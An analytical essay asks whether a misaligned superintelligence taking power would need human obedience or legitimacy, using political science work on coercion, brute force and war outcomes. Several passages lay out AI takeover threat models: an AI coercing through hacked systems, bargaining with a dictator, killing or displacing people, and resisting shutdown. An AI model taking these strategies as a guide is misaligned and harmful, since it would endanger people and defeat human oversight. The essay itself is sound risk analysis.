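# Destruction versus rule: does a superior AI need legitimacy?

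## What is the disagreement, and which distinctions does it turn on?

In the literature on AI risk, a superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every kind of intellectual work, and it is misaligned if its goals differ from the ones people want it to have. Much of this literature is about whether a misaligned superintelligence could take power from humanity, and one point of dispute is how much it would need people's cooperation. Governments, armies and firms rely on large numbers of people to turn up, pass on accurate information and follow instructions. Some writers think an AI would rely on people in the same way, and that this would limit even a vastly superior mind. Others think the comparison is misleading, because an AI might not want to govern anyone.

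The case for reliance is that strong actors often fail to get what they want from weaker ones, because it depends on other people's choices, and people lie, stall, misunderstand and resist. Greater intelligence doesn't remove this problem, so a superior AI would face it too. Adam Elkus makes this case in *AI Can't Beat Stupid* (The New Atlantis, 2023), using the example of Vladimir Putin's invasion of Ukraine. Putin planned it almost alone, but he needed informants, spies and officers to tell him how Ukrainians would react, and at each level they reported what the level above wanted to hear. Elkus also cites the American public health authorities, who could not get people to wear masks during the pandemic, a far smaller task than taking over the world. He grants that none of this decisively refutes the takeover scenarios, but he objects that only the humans in them face what the military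 theorist Clausewitz called friction, the many ways in which the world obstructs a plan.

The reply is that these failures are real but don't matter here. Putin wanted informants and collaborators, but an actor that wants only to kill people, disable them or pursue some unrelated goal does not need them to report honestly or obey. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) sketches this view as the standard narrative, in which a system with alien motives and superhuman abilities would have no interest in cooperating and would just take what it wanted. The paper then disputes part of that narrative.

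Some people who fear an AI takeover reply differently. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical analogies for AI, cites Pizarro, who captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with a few hundred Spaniards and used the empire's chain of command for his own purposes. But Pizarro prevailed because millions of people kept obeying the hierarchy after he seized its top. The example supports the claim that a superior actor could get obedience easily, but not the claim that it could do without obedience. The two claims need different evidence and are easy to confuse.

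### Baldwin's paradox

The puzzle of why strong actors often fail to get their way is much older than the debate about AI. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), the political scientist David Baldwin thought predictions about power failed often enough to need a name, and suggested "the paradox of unrealized power". His examples were that the United States had lost in Vietnam to a far weaker enemy, that Arab governments were defying Washington, and that tiny Israel had a large say in American foreign policy.

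Baldwin considered two explanations for why a stronger side fails to get its way. The first is that it had the means but lacked the skill or the will to use them, or as he put it, "He had the cards but played them poorly". The second is that its means suited a different task, as if it "had a great bridge hand but happened to be playing poker". For example, aircraft with nuclear weapons may help a state deter a nuclear attack, but they were no use for a quick rescue of the *Pueblo*, an American ship that North Korea seized in 1968.

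Baldwin preferred the bridge-hand explanation for two reasons. First, if analysts can always blame a lack of will or skill, they never have to admit that they miscounted the resources. Baldwin imagined an analyst who is baffled that a country with so many two-headed goats and so much smog could have lost a world war, and who concludes that its leaders must have been incompetent. Second, the bridge-hand explanation directs attention to the other party. If A threatens to beat B and B is a masochist, the threat will fail however well A delivers it.

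This rests on a claim about fungibility, meaning how easily one resource can be converted into another or put to a different use. Money is highly fungible, so the owner of an oil field can convert it into a factory fairly easily. Political resources are mostly less fungible. A state cannot trade its nuclear deterrent for the leadership of the Third World, and a resource that helps in one setting can do harm in another. Baldwin remarked that a candidate for mayor of New Haven who threatened the city's voters with nuclear attack would be certain to lose.

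Which explanation is right matters for AI. If strong actors fail mostly because they use their resources badly, we can infer little from their record about a superintelligence, which by definition would use its resources more skillfully. If they fail because they have the wrong kind of resources, skill helps less, and we need to ask what resources a superintelligence would have and what it would try to do with them. Baldwin's argument doesn't quite settle the question, because much of it concerns good method, and he offered low fungibility as a working assumption for analysts to revise as they found contrary evidence. He also allowed that some resources are more fungible than others, and those he listed (money, time, information, and a reputation for credible threats and promises) are much like what people expect an advanced AI to accumulate.

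The AI literature often starts from the opposite assumption. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, follows the philosopher Joe Carlsmith in using "power" for whatever "helps a wide variety of agents pursue a wide variety of objectives". This makes power fungible by definition, which is why writers expect systems with very different goals all to seek it. Baldwin would have objected, because he insisted that any claim about power state, or at least imply, who gets whom to do what. He would have rejected "The AI would be enormously powerful" but accepted "The AI could get the operators of a power station to keep it running", which someone could check against evidence about power stations and their operators.

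Baldwin's demand implies a distinction between influencing people and killing them, though he did not pursue it. He used the word power for all situations in which A gets B to do something B would not otherwise do. A person whom A has killed does nothing, so killing by itself falls outside this definition, though it may frighten others into acting and so give A power over them. Baldwin noted that it would be odd to call a gun a power resource and then discover that the person at the other end wants to be shot. That is true if A wants something from that person, but if A only wants him dead, the gun works whether or not he wants to be shot. The paradox is therefore a finding about influence over people who go on making choices, and it leaves open how often strong actors fail when they aim only to destroy. The political scientist Patricia Sullivan later studied a version of that question using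 data on military interventions.

### Force, threats and what each can get

The economist Thomas Schelling had drawn the missing distinction thirteen years earlier, in "The Diplomacy of Violence", the opening chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*. He separates taking what you want, which he calls brute force, from making someone give it to you, which he calls coercion. A country with enough strength can seize, expel, disarm, confine or exterminate by brute force, and has to reckon only with the enemy's strength. Coercion works on the enemy's wants and fears, so the coercer has to know what the victim values. The victim has to understand what behaviour will bring the pain and what behaviour will avert it, and has to believe that yielding will avert it. A victim who will be killed whatever they do has nothing to decide. The two sides' interests also can't be wholly opposed, since there must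 be something the victim would rather do than suffer.

In Schelling's summary, brute force "can only accomplish what requires no collaboration". He gives the example of an unarmed fighter who can disable a man with a blow, but who needs a "come-along" hold, one that hurts until the man walks, to take him to jail on his own legs. The reply about AI rests on this claim, but people who make it tend to leave out the condition that there must be enough force. "Enough", Schelling wrote, depends on how much the opponent has, so an aim that doesn't require obedience can still be hard to achieve.

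An observer can't always tell brute force from coercion. In Schelling's example, hunting down the Comanches to exterminate them was brute force, while raiding their villages to make them behave was coercion, though the dead might have looked much the same. The classification can also depend on whether one considers individuals or their government. German bombs on London in 1940 were meant to terrify Londoners, but a few casualties would not coerce Churchill's government. For the government, the bombs reduced efficiency because frightened people came late to work. According to *Coercion Theory* (2020), American joint doctrine makes a roughly similar distinction between "annihilation", which leaves the enemy helpless to resist, and "erosion", which persuades the enemy that accepting terms will hurt less than fighting on.

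In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling further divides coercion into deterrence, a threat that keeps someone from starting something, and compellence, a threat that makes someone act or stop acting. I can deter you from driving forward by parking my car across your path and waiting. If I want you to move your car, I have to drive at you fast enough that only you can prevent the crash. Compellence therefore tends to need a deadline and a clear statement of how much compliance is enough. It also needs a credible promise that the pressure will end when the other side gives in, which is hard to demonstrate in advance.

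Baldwin doubted that the distinction between deterrence and compellence was very useful. Anyone can reword a deterrent threat as a compellent one, and some compellent threats, such as "Breathe or I'll shoot", succeed every time. On his account, deterrence looks easier because people use the word for threats against things that were unlikely to happen anyway. Both men seem to be partly right, since Schelling's points about timing and assurance still hold after the rewording in many real cases. Baldwin's version is perhaps more useful for the question about AI, because the difficulty of a demand depends heavily on how far it departs from what people would have done unprompted, whichever word applies. An AI would be asking for much more if it wanted people to build it ten data centres in the middle of a war against it than if it wanted them to leave one remote data centre alone.

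### Compliance, cooperation and legitimacy

Writers on both sides often say that a ruler needs "cooperation" or "legitimacy" as if these came to the same thing. Three notions are worth keeping apart, because any of them can occur without the other two:

- **Compliance** is doing what the power-holder demands, for whatever reason. The residents of an occupied town who stay indoors after curfew comply. They give the occupier no help and may think him a thief.
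- **Cooperation** is active help that the power-holder needs, such as labour, information or administration. A merchant who sells the occupier fuel because the price is good cooperates, though nobody ordered her to sell and she thinks he has no business being there.
- **Legitimacy** here means people's belief that a power-holder is entitled to obedience. A smuggler may sincerely think that parliament has every right to set customs duties, and dodge them anyway.

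The come-along hold is a mixed case because it gets both compliance and some help from the prisoner. Pain makes him walk, even if he doesn't believe the arrest is rightful. So pain alone can secure at least some help. Theories of why rulers need consent are attempts to answer the empirical question of how much help it can secure, and for what sort of work.

Once these terms are separated, some familiar arguments claim more than their evidence supports. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) holds that cooperation requires legitimacy, because an arrangement coordinates people only as long as they keep accepting it. But people also accept arrangements out of fear, habit or profit, without believing they are right, and fuel that a merchant sells only for profit is just as useful. The cases in Elkus have a similar gap. Putin's informants misled him because it suited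 them, whether or not they thought him entitled to rule. The essay therefore supports the weaker conclusion that a mastermind needs reliable cooperation, not that it needs legitimacy. The opposite mistake is to assume that a quiet population believes in its rulers, when it may instead have understood the threat. Denmark came through the Second World War almost unharmed by European standards, but Schelling points out that violence made the Danes submit.

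"Legitimacy" has a second meaning, which causes the most confusion. Political philosophers mostly use the word to mean that a power-holder is morally entitled to rule, whatever people believe. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, uses it in that sense when asking whether a superintelligent authority could ever be legitimate. Rost draws on the philosopher David Estlund, who calls it a fallacy to infer from someone's superior knowledge that he has the right to rule, and on Philip Pettit's view that even a perfectly benevolent ruler dominates people who have no effective way to contest its decisions. Bales likewise counts one agent's power over another as domination only where it is illegitimate. For example, a basketball coach who directs players with their consent does not disempower them.

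These arguments are about the right to rule, and we can't use them to predict whether people would obey. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes people granting legitimacy to AI systems in credit scoring, hiring and medical diagnosis because the outputs seem objective and efficient, and calls this legitimacy often "procedural rather than substantive". It also describes this trust as brittle, since one prominent failure could destroy it. Many people might therefore believe for a time in the authority of an AI that has no moral claim to rule, while nobody believes in the authority of one with an excellent claim. Only this belief can help or hinder a power-holder in practice, so whether a superior AI needs legitimacy to prevail depends on whether it needs people to believe in its authority.

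### Five aims, one valley

An actor that wants the water of an inhabited valley could try to get it in at least five ways, each of which requires something different from the people who live there.

| Aim | What the actor does | What it needs from the inhabitants |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Governs the valley and has its people run the canals and deliver water every year | Lasting compliance from most of them and skilled cooperation from some, such as engineers and clerks |
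| Compel | Threatens to shell the town unless the water board opens the sluice by Friday | One decision by the board, which must understand the threat, believe it and expect safety if it yields |
| Disable | Seizes weapons, cuts roads and power, then pumps the water out itself | No decision; only that they lack the means to stop it |
| Eliminate | Kills the inhabitants and takes the river | No decision; only that they fail to defend themselves or escape |
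| Ignore | Dams the river upstream and lets the fields dry out | Nothing, as long as they don't interfere effectively |

The right-hand column does not include legitimacy. Legitimacy might make rule much easier, since people who think the new governor is entitled to the water need less watching, but that doesn't settle whether rule is impossible without it. It matters less for the other aims, because a water board can open a sluice for someone it regards as a gangster.

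Ruling differs from compelling mostly in how long it lasts. Schelling noted that when compliance has to continue, as with tribute or lasting good behaviour, the coercer needs hostages, some pledge, or a threat it can repeat. An actor that compels the valley every Friday for ten years has in effect started to rule it and taken on a ruler's problems of monitoring and enforcement.

The aims in the lower rows are hard to sustain. Disabled people recover, so the actor has to guard the pumps or strike again. Ignoring the inhabitants works until someone goes upstream with explosives. The actor must then deter, disable or kill them, and so takes on one of the other aims. Earlier choices also limit later ones. An actor that kills the engineers can't later have them run the canals, and one that has shelled the town will find its people harder to govern.

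Needing nothing from the inhabitants is also different from needing nothing from anyone, because somebody has to build the dam and work the pumps. A human conqueror brings people for that. An AI might have machines, or it might depend on the population it is acting against, in which case the valley's pump crews would live in the town. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), a rogue AI would probably need humans for physical work until robots are as dexterous and commonplace as people, and would depend on human industry for energy and hardware.

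People can lose control of their future under any of the five. Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment: domination, in the sense already given; incapacitation, the loss of the capacity to build a decent life, including getting food and shelter; and disenfranchisement, humanity's loss of influence over how civilisation develops. Farmers who lose their river are incapacitated even if nobody has given them an order. "The AI takes over" may mean that it governs people, kills them or dams their river, and evidence about how governments fail bears directly on only the first.

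Claims about AI and power often mix different aims. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. It says authoritarian states could use this advantage for world conquest and total control at home, and rogue states could use it to threaten annihilation. Conquest can mean disabling an army, total control is rule, and a threat of annihilation is usually an attempt to compel or deter. As in Baldwin's bridge hand example, a weapon that disabled an army could leave total control about as hard to achieve as before.

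### Two kinds of actor

It also matters whether the actor is a misaligned superintelligence or a human faction, meaning a person, group, company or government that uses AI to gain power over other people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) discusses both. It predicts that states seeking more international influence will be behind the most powerful AIs, but it also considers a superintelligence with its own aims, which might hack critical systems or steal sensitive information for bargaining leverage. Such an AI would be coercing people, so it would have to meet all the requirements of coercion.

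A faction and a misaligned superintelligence are likely to want different things. A faction usually wants things that only living people can supply, such as taxes, soldiers, labour or deference, so it will often aim to rule. Nobody knows what a misaligned superintelligence would want, and it might want nothing from people at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a case in which such a system diverts resources away from human use, for instance by levelling cities to make room for data centres. People would die as a side effect.

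A human seizure of power and an AI takeover may also differ in timing. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the human seizure would probably come first, because AIs can more easily bring about a seizure of power if they are helping willing humans who already hold a good deal of it. Elkus's example of Putin closely fits a human who seizes power. Whether it also fits an AI is much less clear, and depends on the AI's aim and on how far it can run and grow without people.

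A rogue AI and a dictator can also act together. If the AI still needed human help, it could, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* suggests, offer the dictator technological or political advantages in return for actions that served its own goals. The dictator would need the valley's people to obey him, so the AI would need them too, but only for as long as it needed the dictator.

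## Do strong states fail at destruction, or only at obtaining obedience?

Baldwin's paradox leaves open how well strong actors do when they only want to take or destroy something. Patricia Sullivan, then at the University of Georgia, took up that question in *War Aims and War Outcomes* (2007) and argued that whether a strong state wins depends largely on what it is trying to achieve.

### 122 interventions

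Sullivan studied the 122 wars and military interventions between 1945 and 2001 in which a permanent member of the UN Security Council (the United States, the Soviet Union and later Russia, China, Britain or France) fought a weaker adversary. She placed the strong state's main aim in each case on a scale by how much it depended on the target's compliance. The scale runs from brute-force aims, such as driving an army out of a territory or overthrowing a government, to coercive aims, such as making a foreign government change its policy. Some aims, such as helping a friendly government against rebels, involve both, because the strong state can kill rebels but also needs the population to put up with the government.

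Sullivan counted an intervention as a success if the strong state attained its main aim and the result lasted at least a year. Her statistical model predicted success in more than 75 percent of cases for brute-force aims and in 20 percent for fully coercive ones. Relative military capability had no statistically significant effect on the chance of success.

According to *Power play*, a University of Georgia press release about the study, the model also accounted for whether the target was a state, a guerrilla force or a terrorist group, and whether either side had an ally. It gave the Soviet Union a 7 percent chance of success in its war in Afghanistan and the United States a 93 percent chance in the Gulf War of 1991. It matched the outcomes of 80 percent of the conflicts, but Sullivan had used these same wars to build the model, so that figure measures its fit to past wars rather than its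 ability to forecast new ones.

Her later work supports this. According to the Scholars Strategy Network's profile *Patricia L. Sullivan*, a 2008 paper found that major powers' brute-force interventions lasted 15 months on average and succeeded 75 percent of the time. Interventions that depended on compliance lasted 36 months, and fewer than half achieved their main aim. That success rate is still well above 20 percent, probably because the 2008 figure covers every aim that depended on compliance to some degree, while the 20 percent covers only aims at the coercive extreme. Sullivan and Michael Koch then studied 126 wars that great powers had fought since the Second World War. World Politics Review's *Under the Influence* reported their finding that war nearly always worked for overthrowing a government or defending an ally, but less than a third of the time for imposing political change.

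Sullivan worked on all of these studies, and the wars they cover overlap heavily, so they are not independent replications. We can learn more from scholars who started with other cases or theories, and they agree with her only in part.

### Why the strong give up

When a strong state loses a war like this, its enemy has usually not destroyed its army. The state withdraws because it no longer thinks its aim justifies the losses and expense of the war. Sullivan's theory explains why strong states so often realize this late.

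A strong state will accept only limited losses for a given aim, whether in lives, money or political trouble. It intervenes only if it expects to win with losses below that limit. The actual losses depend partly on how well each side can fight and partly on the target's resolve, meaning how much it will suffer before it yields. How much each matters varies with the aim. To drive an army out of a province, the attacker mostly has to outfight it, and can make a reasonable estimate of its own losses by counting tanks and aircraft. To make a government abandon an ally, the attacker has to hurt that government until it prefers to give in, so resolve matters much more. Resolve is hard to observe from outside, and the target has a reason to exaggerate it, so the attacker has a reason to doubt the target's claims.

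Suppose a government will accept 1,000 dead soldiers and expects to lose 300 in each of two wars. In the first, it is fighting an army in open country and could lose anywhere from 200 to 500 soldiers. In the second, it is trying to change an enemy's policy and could lose anywhere from 50 to 5,000. The government starts both wars. It will finish the first, but it will abandon the second if deaths exceed 1,000.

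On this account, even intelligent, well-led strong states can fail, because they sometimes guess wrong and make bigger errors about some aims than others. A strong state with perfect foresight would hardly ever lose, because it would decline every war that it was going to abandon. But it still wouldn't get any obedience from the people it had declined to fight. A low failure rate can therefore mean either that an actor gets whatever it wants or that it knows what not to attempt.

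A strong state can fail because its aim requires the target's compliance or because it will bear only so much loss. Arguments about AI often confuse these two causes. A state with a brute-force aim can still give up if its losses are too great, while a state with a coercive aim can succeed if it is willing to go on for long enough. According to the political scientist D. Scott Bennett's summary, quoted on Sullivan's *Research* page, her 2012 book *Who Wins?* advises states to match both their destructive capacity and their tolerance for losses to their war aims.

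### What the figures leave out

The gap between 75 and 20 percent is large, but some of it probably comes from how Sullivan classified aims and how wars begin.

Sullivan codes deterrence as a brute-force aim, although Schelling counted it as coercion. If a state sends troops to protect an ally and no invasion follows, the case counts as a brute-force success, though the enemy may have chosen not to invade or may never have intended to. Her choice has some merit, because deterrence doesn't require the enemy to do anything new, and if the enemy does attack, the defenders can try to stop it by fighting. But if deterrence succeeds as often as people think, reclassifying those cases as coercion would narrow the gap between the success rates of brute force and coercion.

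The one-year rule affects what counts as removing a government. Sullivan's data end before the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, but under her definitions the invasion would count as a success if its main aim was to overthrow Saddam Hussein. Baghdad fell within three weeks and he never returned to power. The United States then spent years fighting an insurgency while it tried to establish a government that Iraqis would obey. The overthrow of the Taliban in 2001 would also count as a success, because they didn't retake Kabul until 2021, even though almost everything that came after the overthrow failed.

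Counting Iraq as a success would be absurd if the question is whether war is good policy. It is more defensible if the question is whether strong states can destroy things, because the US-led coalition destroyed Saddam's government and then failed at a different task. But the result depends on which aim the researcher records as the main one. If the aim was "a stable Iraq friendly to Washington", the war is closer to the coercive end of the scale and counts as a failure, or at best a doubtful case.

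I think the selection of wars is a more serious problem. States usually threaten before they fight, and a government that would give in easily does so at that point, so no war enters the data. The wars that do occur are against targets that had already refused, so the 20 percent probably understates how often strong states can obtain compliance by any means, including war. The bias runs the other way for brute-force aims, because strong states start such wars when they expect to win. None of the 122 cases, for example, is an American attempt to conquer the Soviet Union. Both effects widen the measured gap in success rates between brute-force aims and aims that require compliance.

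Selection also makes the result on military capability hard to interpret. All the interveners were much stronger than their targets, so the data show at most that the size of their advantage made little difference. None of them had anything like the advantage people imagine a superintelligence would have. In Sullivan's own theory, military strength should also matter more for some aims than for others, and an average over all aims could hide this.

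Even the brute-force victories usually got some help from the losing side, which is the most important limit on what they show about AI. In 1991 tens of thousands of Iraqi soldiers surrendered because they expected to live, and the coalition didn't have to kill them. An attacker that intends to kill everyone can't convince people for long that surrendering will save them, so it has to fight people who would have surrendered in an ordinary war. Success at overthrowing governments is therefore weak evidence about how easily anyone could destroy a population, which is a much larger task with fewer people willing to stop resisting.

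### Mack on limited wars

More than thirty years before Sullivan, Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975) explained such defeats mainly by cost tolerance. Mack started from a historical reversal in Indochina. France had held it for over sixty years with a local army of about 15,000 men, but after 1946 it sent nearly 200,000 and lost. The United States later sent 500,000 to Vietnam and also had to withdraw.

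Mack's explanation was that the war was limited for France and America, which the Vietnamese could not invade, but total for the Vietnamese, who faced occupation. The strong state had far more soldiers at home, but domestic politics kept it from sending them. Even at their peak, American troops in Vietnam were only about a quarter of one percent of the American population. When survival isn't at stake, a war has to compete for money and attention with everything else a government does. Taxes rise, conscripts ask why they should die, and people begin to object to methods they might have accepted in a war for survival. Mack pointed out that the Allied bombing of German cities provoked no moral outrage in Britain during the Second World War, whereas the bombing of Vietnamese villages caused widespread protest in America.

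The weaker side therefore doesn't have to win battles. At Dien Bien Phu in 1954 the Vietnamese defeated only 3 percent of the French forces in Indochina, but the shock destroyed the French government's will to continue. In Algeria the French general Massu won the Battle of Algiers, and the rebels never regained the military initiative. France still gave up within four years, partly because Massu's use of torture had turned people in France against the war.

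Massu's victory fits Sullivan's distinction well. He could break up the rebel organisation in the city, but France wanted Algeria to remain French, which required millions of Algerians to comply. Mack's theory explains why the French public eventually stopped supporting the war. It explains less well why the same kind of public supports some distant wars to the end. American survival was no more at stake in Kuwait in 1991 than in Vietnam. Under Sullivan's theory, the difference is that America could achieve its aim in Kuwait quickly by defeating an army, and the war ended before domestic opposition had much time to grow.

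Mack also discussed cases in which a strong side would bear much more. The Soviet Union crushed resistance in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968 because it saw its own security at stake. In both countries it got governments that did broadly what it wanted for about two decades or more, so force can obtain compliance even at the difficult end of Sullivan's scale. Mack thought settlers would be harder still to dislodge. White Rhodesians, unlike the British government, could not go home if they lost, and he expected that almost nothing would restrain their use of force. (They did lose power in the end, but only after a long war and under heavy outside pressure.)

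Mack doubted that only democracies tire of such wars, and used Portugal as his example. It was a dictatorship fighting three colonial wars in Africa, and he described divisions inside its ruling elite even though the public could not protest. A group of officers overthrew the regime in April 1974, after he had finished the article, and Portugal left its African colonies. Dictators can suppress voters, but they still depend on an army that bears much of the burden of war.

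### When restraint disappears

Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, agreed with Mack about the politics but disputed his starting point. Great powers often convince themselves that a minor war is vital. Britain fought two small Boer republics in southern Africa because it believed the route to India, and so the empire, depended on them. Mack's theory also doesn't explain why some lopsided wars end quickly while others drag on, or why weak sides have won more often over time even though the gap in power has stayed the same.

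Ivan Arreguín-Toft argued that the outcome depends on how the two sides' strategies match. Direct strategies attack the other side's ability to fight, and indirect ones attack its will to fight. For the strong side, sending an army to destroy an army is direct, and what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, mainly against civilians, is indirect. For the weak side, conventional defence is direct and guerrilla warfare is indirect. If both sides choose direct strategies, or both choose indirect ones, nothing offsets the strong side's advantage and it should win quickly. If one side's strategy is direct and the other's is indirect, the war should drag on and the strong side should lose patience.

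He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998 in which one side was at least five times as strong as the other. He measured strength by multiplying population by armed forces, then halved the strong side's total because it usually had other commitments. Strong sides won 76 percent of the wars in which the two sides' approaches matched, and weak sides won 63 percent of the wars in which the approaches differed. The matched wars lasted 2.7 years on average, and the mismatched ones lasted 4.9.

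The percentages are less impressive than they first look. Arreguín-Toft's breakdown by period implies that only about 22 of 170 wars were mismatched, so weak sides won about 14 of those. They also won nearly a quarter of the other 148, or about 35. More than two thirds of the weak sides' victories therefore came in wars where he expects the strong side to win. Some of the coding also favours his theory. A bombing campaign could count as barbarism because the strong side continued it after its own damage assessments cast doubt on its effectiveness, and he expects barbarism to fail against a conventional defence.

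His account of Vietnam is more useful here because it shows one strong state trying both to destroy and to coerce in the same war. By his measure, the American side was about 53 times as strong. When North Vietnamese units fought pitched battles, the Americans overwhelmingly destroyed them. Rolling Thunder, the bombing campaign of 1965 to 1968, was supposed to hurt North Vietnam until it stopped supporting the guerrillas in the South, and it failed completely. The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the aim was not to destroy the North Vietnamese government. In 1967 he concluded that the North might give in at some level of casualties, but that reaching it would mean something close to genocide.

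So the United States might have been able to do what McNamara described, but it was unwilling to. Arreguín-Toft argues that guerrilla warfare relies on this reluctance. Guerrillas leave their farms, families and towns where the enemy can reach them, and they need civilians to supply food, information and recruits. If the enemy is prepared to destroy the population, the strategy brings ruinous losses and there may be nobody left to win for. In 1900, after losing a capital, the Boer commanders were closely divided over whether to surrender, and their faith in British civility helped persuade them to fight on as guerrillas. The British put Boer civilians in concentration camps, where as many as 28,000 women and children died, and the Boers lost. In the Caucasus, the Russian army felled so much of the Chechen forest that by 1859 it could bring up heavy artillery and shell the mountain fortresses,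 and resistance soon collapsed.

This supports the reply to people who expect humanity to wear down an AI as the Vietnamese wore down America. A guerrilla war works against an enemy that wants the population alive or is unwilling to kill enough of it. But the evidence is limited, because the 76 percent figure combines barbarism against guerrillas with conventional armies fighting each other, so it doesn't show how often barbarism succeeds. Arreguín-Toft also calls barbarism risky, because people at home may find out and other countries may intervene. A misaligned AI might not care what anyone thought of its methods, but it could still have to fight anyone who intervened.

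### Nuclear threats

Nuclear weapons give a state far more destructive power than it could need against most opponents, but they do not seem to make other states more likely to obey its demands. In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) examined more than 200 military threats meant to compel, made between 1918 and 2001, and found that nuclear states were no more likely to succeed than others. They accept that the weapons may help with deterrence.

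The Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* gives figures from a later book by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann. Demands by nuclear states succeeded 20 percent of the time, and demands by other states succeeded 32 percent of the time. When only the state making the demand had nuclear weapons, the rate was 16 percent. But nuclear states succeeded only 10 times, which implies about 50 attempts, so coding a few cases differently could noticeably change the comparison.

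Not everyone accepts the conclusion. Matthew Kroenig argued that nuclear superiority does help states in crises, in a study published in the same journal issue (CNAS 2014). In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, reviewers of the book pointed out that ambitious states and states in dangerous places are more likely to build nuclear weapons, which may bias any comparison with states that didn't. One of them, Beardsley, questioned the book's method for deciding which state was the challenger, citing the Cuban Missile Crisis. It is hard to say whether the challenger there was the Soviet Union, which put missiles in Cuba, or the United States, which demanded their removal.

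Success rates alone don't measure how much power a weapon gives, because the demands themselves may also differ. Suppose nuclear states demand provinces and get them a third of the time, while other states demand apologies and get them a third of the time. The success rates are equal, but the nuclear states are getting more. A state may even make a demand that it expects the other side to reject, so that it has an excuse for a war it already wants.

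Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, try to account for selection by dividing nuclear threats into two groups. In some crises, the target knows about the other side's weapons from the start and can back out early. The targets that stay in think they can hold out, so the balance of weapons no longer predicts who will win. In other cases, the threat takes the target by surprise, and a large nuclear advantage should help. Downes and Glaser find that 30 percent of threats succeed overall, and say that the successes generally fit this pattern. *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, the version published in *Security Studies* in 2026, makes the same argument, and its abstract criticises both camps for neglecting selection.

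For AI, why nuclear threats fail matters more than exactly how often they do. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that a threat to compel is more credible if the state could simply seize what it is demanding, or could punish a refusal with little harm to itself. Nuclear weapons allow neither, because they would ruin most things worth seizing and using them would bring enormous harm to the user. The target can therefore refuse without much fear that the state will carry out its threat.

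Nuclear weapons are unusually clumsy, so this explanation supports a narrower conclusion than the one often drawn from the finding, which is that destructive power in general can't obtain obedience. An AI that could disable one power station or kill one official, with little loss to itself and no one able to retaliate, would meet both of the conditions that nuclear weapons fail. It would still need people to do what it asked, but they would have much better reason to believe its threats.

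### Whether the two causes would apply to an AI

An AI would need compliance whenever its aim required people to keep acting in some way. If it wanted a foreign ministry to change its policy or a workforce to keep running a port, it would face the same difficulty as the states in Sullivan's data. Greater intelligence might help it estimate how much people would endure, since it could read their messages, compare them with thousands of past cases and notice when they were bluffing. But people often don't know their own resolve until they face the choice. German leaders expected bombing to break the British in 1940, but it made the British more determined. An AI that predicted this would avoid a mistake, but it still wouldn't have a way to make the British surrender.

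A superior AI could also try to change what people want, by persuading or deceiving them. We can learn little from the war data about how well that would work, because an occupying army is rarely in a good position to persuade anyone.

Limited tolerance for losses and expense is less likely to restrain an AI in the way it restrains states. In Mack's account, the pressure to stop fighting comes from voters, conscripts, taxpayers and rival politicians. A misaligned AI acting on its own would have none of these, and if it thought that people would otherwise shut it down, its position would be closer to that of the Rhodesian settlers than to that of the British government. A human faction with an AI would still face some of this pressure. Replacing soldiers with machines would end conscription and deaths among its own troops, but the faction would still have to pay for the fighting and deal with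 members who wanted the money spent elsewhere.

Even so, an AI could have reasons to stop. If it cared about something unrelated to people, a long war would use up energy and equipment it wanted for other purposes, so it might prefer to make a deal or go elsewhere. An attacker willing to lose everything can also run out of what it needs to keep fighting. How much loss it will accept before giving up is therefore a separate question from how much damage it can survive.

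Removing each of the two causes also has a different effect. If we remove the limit on what the attacker will bear but keep its need for compliance, it faces something like McNamara's problem without his reluctance. It can go on hurting people for as long as it likes. Some populations will give in, as the Hungarians did. Others might not give in until most of them were dead, by which point the attacker would have lost much of the labour or cooperation it was fighting for.

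If we instead remove the need for compliance but keep the limit on the losses a state will accept, strong states already do well. America had a fairly low tolerance for casualties in 1991 but still drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The usual explanations for why the strong lose would not apply to an AI with neither restriction. It would still need enough force, and it would face people who had no reason to surrender. Mack noticed that in Nazi-occupied Europe, where most people at first thought surrender was the better option, Communists often led the resistance because for them surrender meant extermination.

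## Why do rulers need cooperation, and whose?

Philosophers and sociologists have long argued that nobody can rule by force alone, because rule has to last. They are probably right, but they often leave unclear whose support a ruler needs.

In the valley example, a governor needs a staff of guards and clerks to carry out his orders. If he wants the harvest, he also needs the productive population, which consists of the farmers and canal engineers. He may want everyone else, such as the shepherds in the hills, only to keep out of his way. Most of the classic arguments for legitimacy are about the guards. The governor might need them to believe in his right to govern but need no such belief from the farmers, let alone the shepherds.

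### Guards and clerks

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the First Principles of Government*, was surprised at how easily a few people govern the many. The many are stronger, so Hume concluded that rulers have only opinion to support them. He called one kind of opinion the opinion of interest, which is the belief that government brings general benefits and that the existing one is about as good as any that could easily replace it. The other kind is the opinion of right, which is the belief that someone has a right to power or to property. Only belief in a ruler's right to power is legitimacy. People who hold only the opinion of interest find the government useful and may not care how it came to power.

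Hume also explained why fear can't replace opinion. A tyrant can't hurt many people alone. His subjects fear him because they expect others to carry out his threats, so fear can strengthen an existing authority but can't create one. However, Hume allowed that a tyrant's power may rest on "the presumed opinion of others", which need not include any belief in his rights. A guard who despises the tyrant may still shoot if he thinks the next guard will shoot him for refusing. If every guard reasons this way, the tyrant is safe even though nobody believes he has a right to rule, at least until the guards find out what the others think.

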